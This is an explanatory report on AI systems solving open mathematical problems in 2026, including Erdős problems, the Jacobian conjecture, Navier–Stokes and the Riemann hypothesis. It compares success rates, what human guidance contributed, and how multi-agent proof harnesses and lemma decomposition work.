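The AI systems in these tests received every problem already stated. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but write that they have no concrete proposal for testing this skill. Stating a problem can be much of the work, as Sucharit Sarkar's problem in the June round shows. The problem defines a new kind of space, and the task is to determine whether that space is contractible, meaning that it can be shrunk continuously to a point. Sarkar said that the novelty lay in the definition, and that the space's properties were fairly easy to deduce once one understood it. All four systems solved the problem, including Momus, which solved no others.

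Solvers could also be confident that each problem had a fairly short proof, because somebody had already solved it and First Proof had announced a maximum length for the solutions. The Chinese students who met a version of Erdős Problem 397 in an exam had the same advantage. Four of the ten June problems even stated exactly what to prove. The test excluded questions that the contributors had tried and failed to answer, although researchers spend much of their time on such questions.

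Unlike competition problems, open problems come with no guarantee of a solution, though someone has still posed them. AI systems have solved some of them, including a 1946 geometry conjecture that OpenAI disproved in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI claimed full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had tried.

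## Which open problems have AI systems solved, and who chose them?

By November 2026, AI systems had solved several open problems that specialists had worked on for decades. How much these successes show about AI's ability to do research mathematics depends on who chose each problem, what people contributed, how they checked the answer, and how many other problems the system failed to solve.

### The unit-distance conjecture

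In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be distance 1 apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid does better. The squared distance between two grid points has the form a² + b², and some numbers have this form in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 turns these into unit distances. Larger grids allow numbers with more such representations, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

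On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large n. Any such δ refutes the conjecture, however small. TensorFeed reports that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The construction comes from algebraic number theory. Since a² + b² factors as (a + bi)(a − bi), the number of ways to write a number as a² + b² depends on how it factors among the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi with a and b integers. Number fields generalize this setting by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. According to Liu, the disproof uses number fields and an argument of Golod and Shafarevich. Their work implies that some number fields have an infinite tower of larger fields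 above them, whose arithmetic complexity grows only in proportion to their size. Roughly, this keeps the gain over n at a fixed power of n, whereas the grid's gain is a power that shrinks toward zero as n grows.

Number theorists already knew these tools, but applying them to a question about points in the plane is far from the school algebra that solved Erdős Problem 397. OpenAI came across the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. TensorFeed describes the model as general-purpose, with no tools built for this problem. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, and Liu writes that many others consider it worthy of a top journal. The original proof was 18 pages long, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most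 of the extra length came from a deep theorem that the original proof could cite but nobody had formalized.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has an inverse that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant, computed from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. Wherever the determinant is nonzero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that a polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere must have a polynomial inverse, so it could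 never send two different points to the same place, even if they were far apart.

Alpöge's counterexample is a polynomial map of degree 7 on triples of complex numbers. Its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, but it sends two different points to the same point. Anyone with computer algebra software can check this without following the reasoning that led to the map. They can differentiate the polynomials, confirm that every variable cancels from the determinant, and substitute the two points. Researchers verified it within a day in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. However, as Liu points out, experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

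An AI system can test candidates of this kind itself, so it can search for a long time with little risk of accepting a wrong answer. In August, Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced another such object, a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. It was the smallest size for which no one knew whether such a matrix existed. A computer can check the matrix by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

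*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that most open problems lack this convenience because they ask for a proof of a general statement. It also lists the Jacobian counterexample among recent results for which the amount of human guidance is unclear.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Companies rarely disclose their failures, so the successes they announce can't be used to calculate a success rate. To measure one, Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems then open on his site, and Epoch AI ran five models on all 68. Bloom picked the problems that seemed most difficult and interesting, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI systems had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

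Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove a Lean version of each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. It had no human guidance or internet access, but it could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems, and the other four models solved none. Those four included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had scored at or near the maximum in Cline's olympiad test. A model can therefore do that well on olympiad problems and still solve no hard open problems, at least under this budget and with the extra work of writing proofs in Lean.

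GPT-6 Astra solved three more of the conjectures in attempts that exceeded the cost limit or used other settings. Its attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 172 completed attempts on other conjectures in the set failed.

One of the three was Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It asks how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if different selections from them must always have different sums. For n = 4, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by constructing a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero and turning them into sets whose largest number is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

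The disproof for Problem 74, one of the two problems that counted towards the score, is much harder to check than the Jacobian counterexample. The problem concerns infinite networks of points and edges in which, for every finite part, removing a few edges lets the points be coloured with two colours so that no edge joins points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of edges to remove grew with the size of the part. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours are always enough if this number grows slowly enough. The proof is elementary, but it has to cover every such network, so checking a single example can't confirm it.

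Lean has verified these five solutions, so they are very likely to be correct, but verification doesn't measure how original they are. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to known methods may be enough to solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell such a change from a new idea.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It claimed 372 full or partial solutions, each of which is a family of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result along with its consequences or alternative proofs. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

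The boldest claims include a proof of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human who proved this would instantly win a Fields Medal.

OpenAI began assembling sets of unsolved research problems once its models could solve olympiad-style ones, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model had. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If the mathematicians are right, the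 release contains some evidence about discovery, the stage of research that the other tests leave out.

OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT regards this as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI admitted exceptions to the usual procedure, including the work on the zeta function, where people edited the write-up.

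The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI revised another 14, some of them to repair proofs.

Two reports differ on how much of the release has a Lean proof, but by either count Lean had not checked most of the main results. Hindustan Times (2026) counted 127 solved problems with a Lean proof, which would be 34 per cent of the 372 families, while Techno-Science (2026) put the share at about 42 per cent of the main results. OpenAI has promised to keep adding formalizations, which may explain part of the difference.

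Independent confirmation has been slow. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory papers, considered seven of them notable, and found only one with a Lean proof. Liu reports that OSVerify, an error-finding system he says his group developed, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Such mistakes can be minor, and Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable.

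The best support comes from Bloom's 68 conjectures. By 29 October, 17 of them had solutions, many from OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom chose the conjectures before anyone knew the answers, so OpenAI couldn't have made these results look more important by deciding afterwards which ones mattered.

### Three success rates

Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on Bloom's list in December 2025. By Liu's count, it autonomously solved four problems that were really open.

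| System | Who chose the problems | Problems tried | Reported successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | Google DeepMind took every problem marked open on Bloom's site | 700 | 4 problems | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with a $300 limit | Bloom, for interest and difficulty | 68 | 2 conjectures | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model | OpenAI | About 4,000 | 372 families | About 9% |

The rates in the table measure different things, so they don't show a fifteenfold improvement in less than a year. Aletheia tried easy and hard problems alike, and its four successes are what remained after people had removed answers already in print. Published solutions can be mistaken for new ones. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found published solutions that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced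 a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

GPT-6 Astra faced harder problems on average and had to write its proofs in Lean, so a correct argument that it failed to formalize would have counted as a failure. Its success rate also depends on the budget, since counting every attempt raises the number of conjectures it solved from two to five, or 7 per cent.

The 9 per cent for OpenAI's unreleased model divides a number of families by a number of problems, so it isn't really a success rate. It may be too high, because some families contain only partial solutions and some of the proofs may be wrong. It may also be too low, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Nobody outside the company can tell, because it hasn't published the list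 of failures. A fair comparison would give all three systems the same problems, budget and standard of proof.

### The two Navier–Stokes claims

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time, for example because its speed grows without limit.

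On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The force drives the fluid from rest into a vortex that shrinks and speeds up, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* OpenAI had started working on the problem a week earlier, after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. It used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean.

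Sources disagree about whether this solves the prize problem, because the result involves a force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats it as a solution, while Liu writes that it is not the unforced Millennium Problem. Clay's official description, written by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, A to D, and asks for a proof of any one of them. Statements A and B assert that smooth flows stay smooth when the force is zero. Statements C and D assert that breakdown occurs for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, so a correct proof would satisfy the official wording. But A could be true even if C is, since A concerns only unforced fluids. The result would leave open whether unforced flows stay smooth, which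 many mathematicians regard as the real question.

In September, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported a claimed proof that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not accepted at the time. The Lean version runs to about 230,000 lines, but critics dispute whether its formal statement matches the informal one. Scientific American reports that researchers have also accused OpenAI of using their ideas without proper credit in this proof and in two of ten results it released in August. OpenAI denies the accusation about the Navier-Stokes proof.

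On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge posted a proof of breakdown with no outside force, which would settle the question under either reading. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 79-page Navier–Stokes paper comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean but depends on a numerical calculation that the two had not released. Liu writes that nobody has independently checked the proof. AI systems helped throughout, but Buckmaster and Alpöge chose the problem and had already spent months working with language models on related equations, starting from ideas by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Even if the proof is correct, it will be hard to tell how much of it the AI systems could have found without Buckmaster and Alpöge.

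## Can AI systems sustain long mathematical projects?

The solutions in First Proof's October round ran to at most twelve pages, but some research proofs run to several hundred, and the chance of an error grows with length. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a 500-step proof has only about a 0.7 per cent chance of being right throughout. If checking and repair remove nine errors in ten, each step is 99.9 per cent reliable and the chance for the whole proof rises to about 61 per cent.

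This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. A system that misunderstands a definition may get twenty steps wrong at once. Clustering means the calculation underestimates how often the prover succeeds, because the same number of errors falls in fewer proofs. But it can make checking less useful, because a checker that shares the prover's misunderstanding will miss the mistake. Liu describes a draft proof about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, in which twelve separate rounds of checking by leading models found no error. OSVerify, his group's error-finding system, then found one. If each round independently had a 50 per cent chance of catching the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would be about 1 in 4,000.

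Checking may also catch fewer than nine in ten errors on research problems. Liu reports tests of OSVerify with a deliberately weak language model, tuned to reject at most 5 per cent of correct solutions. It rejected 70 per cent of the wrong solutions to problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, but only 58 per cent of the wrong solutions to First Proof problems. Extra training raised these figures to 90 and 62 per cent. The developers kept First Proof problems out of the training data, which may explain part of the gap. If checking removed 62 per cent of the errors in individual steps, the 500-step proof would succeed about 15 per cent of the time, though stronger models would presumably do better.

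### Provers, referees and shared facts

Liu and his collaborators have built three harnesses for long proofs. The simplest, Rethlas, has two agents. One writes a candidate proof as a series of lemmas, and the other referees it and lists any errors and gaps. They repeat this until the referee finds none.

In Rethlas, the prover keeps its memory from round to round. Each referee starts fresh and sees only the written proof and its references, so it can't be swayed by the reasoning that led the prover to a mistake. Rethlas also stores failed attempts in searchable notes so that the prover doesn't repeat them.

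Danus works more like a research group, with a main agent that assigns small problems to between three and nine workers and a referee that checks each result. Accepted results, which Liu calls facts, go into a shared network that records how they depend on one another. Workers can use a fact without rereading its proof, and if a fact turns out to be wrong, Danus removes it along with everything that depends on it. Pharos, the successor to Danus, assigns harder tasks to stronger models and adds a record of which strategies are under way and what to try next.

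Liu compares the harnesses with similar models working alone through their web interfaces.

| Problem | Model alone | With a harness |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas: proof in 44 minutes |
| A conjecture about polynomials attached to matroids | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: unfinished | Rethlas: counterexample in 5 hours |
| Tangent classes of matroids | GPT-5.5 Pro: no progress | Danus: proof in about 5 days |
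| A criterion for finding rational curves | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with expert guidance: no solution | Pharos: proof in 20 hours |

The tangent-class proof shows why the referee matters so much. Danus established 3,157 facts, and the main theorem needed 499 of them, in chains of up to 54 facts. If 1 per cent of accepted facts were wrong, the chance that all 499 were right would be less than 1 per cent. Liu acknowledges that Danus's referee occasionally accepts false facts. Even the 44-minute proof contained a small mistake, citing a survey theorem that didn't include the statement the proof needed.

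Liu works on the systems and chose the examples, and he describes his notes as biased. The harnesses also had more time and computing power than a web interface provides. Danus ran seven workers for about 50 active hours, so the extra computation might explain much of the gain. In First Proof's independent tests, the ProofCouncil harness beat its main model alone by only one or two problems out of ten, at 27 and 52 times the cost.

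### The Grothendieck constant

The Grothendieck constant measures how far an easy version of a hard problem can overestimate the answer. The hard problem is to choose a sign, +1 or −1, for every row and column of a table of numbers. Each entry is multiplied by the signs of its row and column, and the sum of these products should be as large as possible. Replacing the signs with vectors of length 1 gives a problem that computers can solve quickly, but its largest sum may be too big. The constant, K, is the smallest number such that the easy answer is never more than K times the true one. Mathematicians knew that K lay between about 1.677 and 1.782, so its first decimal place was uncertain.

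*Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI system helped the researchers raise the lower bound on the constant to 6π/11, about 1.714, which establishes that its first decimal digit is 7. The system ran from 16 June to 24 July 2026, in about 240 sessions. A reasoning model, at first GPT-5.5 Pro, chose directions and developed arguments, while a coding agent ran computations. Each session left a report for later sessions. The researchers gave about forty directives through a file that the agents checked as they worked.

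The system first tried to lower the upper bound by looking for better rounding schemes, which are methods for turning the vectors back into signs. In sessions 12 to 17 it tried six ideas, which all failed for the same reason, and then began a seventh.

At session 18, the researchers told the system to stop looking for a better scheme and try to prove that the obstruction applied to every scheme. Such a proof would give a lower bound on K, because Assaf Naor and Oded Regev had proved that mixtures of these schemes can come arbitrarily close to its true value. The change of direction was decisive, although Li and colleagues say it contained no new mathematics. The original problem statement had suggested the approach, and the system had collected the evidence for it without connecting the two.

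The system soon proved a limit for two-dimensional schemes but spent fourteen sessions failing to extend it to all dimensions and to mixtures. The researchers then told it to spend several sessions on theory alone, and in session 56 it found the central idea. A mixture averages the schemes in it, but the system's earlier attempts had used quantities that don't average. It looked instead for a linear inequality, because one that holds for each scheme also holds for their average. It proved that b₃ ≥ 2b₁ − 11/6, where b₁ and b₃ are coefficients of a function that measures a scheme's quality. The researchers told it to complete this version before trying for a stronger one, and it produced a full write-up about a day after finding the idea. They then checked the proof themselves.

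Li and colleagues conclude that the system was good at carrying out a plan but much less reliable at choosing one. It also had trouble keeping an accurate record of its own work. In session 4 it built a quick numerical test with a warning that the scores were safe only for exploration. Later summaries left out the warning, and in session 44 one of those scores became the record upper bound. The system had proved a criterion in session 8 that would have exposed the mistake, but the summaries no longer included it. The system had to prove the criterion again before withdrawing the bound, 25 days after recording it.

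The system rewrote its summary about 200 times. If each rewrite had a 99 per cent chance of keeping a given warning, the warning would have a 13 per cent chance of remaining after all of them. Long projects can therefore go wrong even when every step was right at the time.

Nobody ran the same system without the directives, so it might eventually have changed direction by itself. But after seventeen sessions it still hadn't, despite a written hint and six failures pointing the same way.

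### Zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lies on a particular vertical line in the complex plane. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the nontrivial zeros lie on this line. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this lower bound to 67.2 per cent.

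Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model with their own tasks. They tested ideas numerically against known zeros, reviewed each other's proofs, and searched 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found the result. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

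In the proof, Claude combined several existing lines of work, which supplied most of the tools. Roughly, the proof uses a quadratic form, a kind of generalized sum of squares, in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones. Two averages then limit how many zeros can be off the line.

Two Anthropic mathematicians, including Levent Alpöge, checked the paper, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it at short notice. Anthropic also published an annotated transcript of one subagent's work, according to which the "referees" in the run were other Claude subagents. The transcript is only a partial record of how the idea arose, because it omits the model's private reasoning and Claude wrote the annotations.

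James Maynard of the University of Oxford thought the problem had needed a new idea and that Claude seemed to have supplied one, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. But he saw no way for the method to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Even a proof that 100 per cent of the zeros lie on the critical line would allow exceptions, because there are infinitely many zeros.

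Andrew Sutherland called the result further evidence that AI can do interesting research, as opposed to solving specific problems that people give it. This is partly right, because Claude moved from the question it received to one on which it could make progress. But raising the 41.6 per cent figure was already a well-known goal, so choosing it required much less judgement than inventing a new question.

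Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism, though a single run can't confirm this. A simple program could have sent the same messages, but somebody still had to decide that it was worth continuing after 650 failures. Persistence worked here but wasted time in the early sessions of the Grothendieck project, and the number of failed attempts doesn't show whether persisting will help.

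### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge worked with Claude to find a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he announced on 20 November 2026. The proof has since passed independent checks in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he told a Turkish broadcaster after graduating from Harvard in 2014 that solving the problem was his dream.

Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins on 6 October with a determinant related to the work of Sergei Stepanov. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi traces this entry to an announcement by OpenAI, which published its 722 manuscripts that day. If so, one of the starting points came from another company's model. By 20 October Alpöge had settled on a weighted sum over powers of primes as the quantity to bound. According to Mint (2026), he said the discovery came late on 15 November. The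 last entry, dated 16 November, about six weeks after the first, reads "GRH", for the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

In 1969 Stepanov introduced a way to prove a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, about curves over finite number systems. His method uses polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity. For example, (x − 1)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 1. A polynomial can't have more zeros, counted with multiplicity, than its degree, so high multiplicity at each point limits the number of points. Calculus can detect multiplicity in polynomials, but whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

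Alpöge says he brought two ideas together and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain, about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X. Accounts differ on who thought of using a chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* attributes the chain to Alpöge and its length to Claude, while Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, attributes both to Claude. Alpöge, as quoted by thezvi, says that earlier ideas "led us to examine chaining theta lifts", which suggests joint work.

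His account is the main evidence about who did what, but it has limits. He wrote it within days of the discovery, and parts of it paraphrase Claude's summary of mathematics he had not yet mastered. He warned in a footnote that these parts "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic declined to comment to reporters, and the announcement did not name the version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

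*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an independent study of the proof, locates the difficulty in a single estimate, an upper bound on combinations of sums over primes. Known kinds of analysis then show that a zero to the right of the critical line would contradict this bound, and a symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros to the left. The estimate uses the theta lifts, so it is also the part of the proof where Alpöge says he relied most on Claude.

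Mathematicians have not yet written out this estimate in full in ordinary mathematical prose. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working draft, prepared with AI help, that reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves the key bound unproved. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, two much longer AI-assisted accounts exist, but people have not fully reviewed them, and nobody has documented a serious error in the proof. Until experts understand the estimate, they can't judge independently how original Claude's part was.

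The original Lean proof also needed less reasoning than its 17 million lines suggest. Alpöge said that the code contained many unnecessary developments, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. This is still a very long argument, but checking it in Lean almost eliminates the risk that errors will accumulate, as they can in a long prose proof.

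### What people contributed

| | Grothendieck constant | Zeta zeros | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 38 days | Two sessions, including a day and a half of coordinated work | About six weeks |
| Choice of goal | Researchers chose both bounds | Sumner set the hypothesis, and Claude moved to a related question | Alpöge |
| People's main input during the work | About forty directives, including the decisive change of direction | Encouragement | Ideas from number theory and the overall direction |
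| AI's main input | The linear inequality and most of the proof | The combination of known methods, the proof and the paper | The length of the chain and much of the later argument |

The amount of human guidance doesn't track the importance of the result. The zeta-zero run had the least mathematical guidance, and the most important result came from a specialist who had prepared for the problem since he was a student. The three projects used different models on different problems, so they can't show whether newer models need less guidance. All three succeeded, so they also don't show how often such projects fail.

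In two of the three cases, and in some of Liu's smaller examples, a mathematician supplied the direction and the AI system did much of the technical work. Rethlas found a counterexample to the matroid conjecture but did not connect the construction to a second, closely related conjecture. Human authors developed the construction into a general method and refuted both conjectures. In another project, Henry Bosch suggested that two problems about geometry and motion might fit into one framework, and within an hour Pharos produced a definition that made this work.

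A direct way to measure the value of human guidance is to run the same system on the same problem with and without it. Liu reports one such comparison, with a single run of each kind. On the rational-curve problem, Pharos took just under 20 hours by itself. With hints from experts at the start, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes.

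## Can research be broken into competition-style subproblems?

In the Grothendieck project, the AI system carried out plans well but chose them badly. That weakness matters less if someone can always cut a research proof into pieces no harder than an olympiad problem. A system that gets full marks at the IMO would then have most of the ability it needs, and would only have to work for longer.

The argument for this view starts from the fact that a formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. A program that generates every valid proof in order of length will therefore eventually reach a proof of any provable statement. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, but Minhyong Kim says that practising mathematicians hardly ever worry about this (quoted in He 2026, *Calabi-Yau at 50*).

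In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) compares hard reasoning to long multiplication. Anyone who knows the times tables can work out 437 × 82 on paper by chaining together automatic steps. He writes that if AI systems progress from 100-step arguments to 1,000 steps and then 10,000, moving from school mathematics to research may only require a large multiple of the same ability. He doubts that this would be enough, because people would have to check the output for errors.

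He also describes a small test of the idea, carried out in May 2025. Part of a number theory project needed a proof that the zeta function has absolute value at least 1 near s = 1. A specialist sees this at once, because the function grows without limit there, but a complete formal proof takes many steps. AlphaProof found a proof that Lean accepted, although its training problems came from olympiads and never involved this kind of analysis. Results on First Proof's lemmas also support the idea, since one system solved nine of ten in October. In both cases, however, a mathematician had already chosen which subproblems to separate from the larger research.

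### What a lemma saves

Critics of the view say that finding the subproblems is the hard part. Suppose a proof has twelve steps and a solver has ten options at each, so that there are 10¹² possible paths and only one works. If somebody supplies the lemmas that the proof reaches after four and eight steps, the solver has three separate four-step searches with 10⁴ paths each. That makes 30,000 paths in total, about 33 million times fewer.

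All of this saving comes from knowing the right lemmas. If every path leads to a different statement, there are 10⁸ possible pairs of lemmas, and searching the three gaps for every pair would take 3 × 10¹² attempts, more than the original search. But the solver doesn't have to guess the lemmas very precisely. If it can narrow the possibilities to a thousand pairs, one of them right, it needs at most 3 × 10⁷ attempts, about 33,000 times fewer than without lemmas.

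Real proofs are easier than this in one way, because a theorem usually has more than one proof. They are also harder, because a step can introduce an object that isn't in the problem statement, such as the number fields in the unit-distance disproof, and no list of ten options could include every such object.

Lemmas also make proofs shorter, because a proof can use the same lemma many times. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that removing the lemmas from a proof can lengthen it by a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). So a solver that lacks the right lemmas may be left with a chain of elementary steps that is finite but far too long for any computer to write down.

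### Provers that propose their own lemmas

Several recent systems try to break problems into subproblems on their own. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a method in which a general-purpose language model first plans a proof in ordinary language. The model then writes the plan in Lean as a series of intermediate claims, with the word "sorry" in place of each missing proof. Lean accepts this word as a placeholder, so the system can work on each claim separately.

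ByteDance's Seed-Prover turns the intermediate claims into free-standing lemmas. According to *Seed-Prover* (2025), this shows how much of the main problem remains and lets the system combine lemmas from different attempts. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a successor that submits one lemma at a time and stores each one that Lean accepts, so it never has to prove the same lemma twice. In the calculation above, storing proved lemmas reduces 10⁴ × 10⁴ × 10⁴ to 10⁴ + 10⁴ + 10⁴.

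A proposed lemma may be false, in which case a prover could search for a proof forever. AlphaProof therefore tries to prove each statement and its negation at the same time. When an olympiad problem requires an answer, a language model suggests about a hundred candidates, and Kontorovich reports that AlphaProof quickly disproves around 98 of them. When the system in *MerLean-Prover* (2026) fails to prove a lemma, it uses a language model to assess whether the lemma is true, and considers splitting it only if the model's answer is yes.

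Some cuts follow from the form of the statement. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), which concerns proofs that software is correct, prints the instructions it gives its model for splitting a theorem:

- To prove "P and Q", prove P and Q separately.
- To prove something about a recursive structure, prove the base case and then the inductive step.
- To prove that A = D, prove that A = B, B = C and C = D.
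- If the statement involves alternatives, prove each case separately.

The third instruction already requires some invention, because the prover has to come up with B and C, but the others are close to mechanical. None of them would lead anyone from points in the plane to number fields.

Rethlas, one of Liu's harnesses, is more flexible. It tries several ways of dividing up a problem at once and shares the difficulties met in each attempt with the others. If they all fail, Liu writes, it looks for a shared obstruction and uses it to plan the next round. This is sensible, but finding a shared obstruction doesn't show what to do about it, and in the Grothendieck project the researchers worked that out.

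*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) was an early test of how much decomposition helps. Albert Jiang, Sean Welleck and colleagues gave an automated prover formal outlines that a language model had written from informal proofs, and the prover's success rate on competition problems rose from 20.9 to 39.3 per cent. This gain depends on having an informal proof to outline, which a researcher lacks when starting on a problem.

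The effect on research problems is harder to isolate. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google's multi-agent system significantly outperformed single calls to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think on 100 research-level problems, but the system also used more computing power. On a combinatorics problem, separating the theory from the programming helped. On a representation theory problem, the system looked up the exact statements of theorems in the literature and applied them, whereas the single models tried more general theorems and couldn't match the conditions to the problem. Here the improvement came from finding a suitable theorem, and dividing the problem up better might not have helped.

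Breaking a problem into parts doesn't help if one part is as hard as the whole problem. GPT-5.5 Pro's attempt at Larry Guth's First Proof problem failed for this reason: the theorem it cited was essentially the one it had to prove. Even when a proof is already known, people have sometimes divided it into parts themselves instead of leaving that to the AI. In September 2025, the company Math, Inc. announced that its Gauss agent had formalized a classical version of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number. According to Kontorovich, the mathematician Jared Lichtman broke the proof into parts, and Gauss translated and proved them.

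### Solving problems and building theories

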